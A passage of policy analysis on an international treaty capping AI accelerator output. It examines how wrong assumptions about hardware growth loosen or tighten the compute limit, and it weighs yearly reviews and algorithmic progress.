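| Output in 2032 relative to the intended level | Actual growth 15% | Actual growth 36% | Actual growth 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed growth 15% | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Assumed growth 36% | 0.37 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Assumed growth 69% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1 |

Underestimating growth makes the cap looser than intended, and the main harm is less time to react if a country breaks the treaty. Suppose a country could use the world's whole stock of accelerators at half its peak speed for a training run of 10²⁹ operations, a size chosen only for illustration. If the limit stayed at one million accelerators a year and each lasted four years, the run would take 76 days in 2032 at 15% growth but only 12 days at 69%. No single country would hold the whole stock, so real times would be longer, but the ratio between them would be the same.

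Assuming too much growth makes the cap stricter than intended. Hospitals, companies and researchers would get less compute than the parties agreed to allow, and accelerators would cost more. Higher prices would make smuggling more profitable and give governments a reason to leave the treaty. At the extreme, negotiators who assumed 69% growth when the true rate was 15% would permit only a tenth of the compute they intended.

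Underestimating and overestimating growth in compute per accelerator lead to equally large proportional errors, but a cap that is too loose takes longer to correct. Suppose negotiators assume growth of 15% a year, the true rate is 36%, and accelerators last four years. By the end of 2032, the stock of compute would be 2.2 times the intended size. Even if all production then stopped, it would take three years for enough accelerators to retire. If negotiators instead assumed 36% and the true rate was 15%, the stock would be about half the intended size. Correcting that would require roughly 900,000 more accelerators of the 2032 model, which factories could make in a year if they still had the capacity.

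Scher and colleagues set their training limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. Anyone who shares their view of the risk has the same reason to assume fast hardware growth. Someone who thinks the danger is small would give more weight to the lost benefits and assume slower growth.

Frequent reviews would reduce the need to choose a growth assumption in advance. If negotiators assume that compute per accelerator grows 15% a year and the true rate is 69%, compute output is 10 times the intended level after six years but only 1.5 times after one. A yearly review could set the next limit from the published specifications of accelerators on sale. Getting the parties to agree to each cut would be harder.

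Better algorithms could outweigh any of these errors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. If hardware performance also grows 36% a year, the same number of new accelerators could do about four times as much each year as the year before. Even if the forecast of hardware growth were exact, most of the loosening would therefore remain unless the treaty also slowed research on algorithms.
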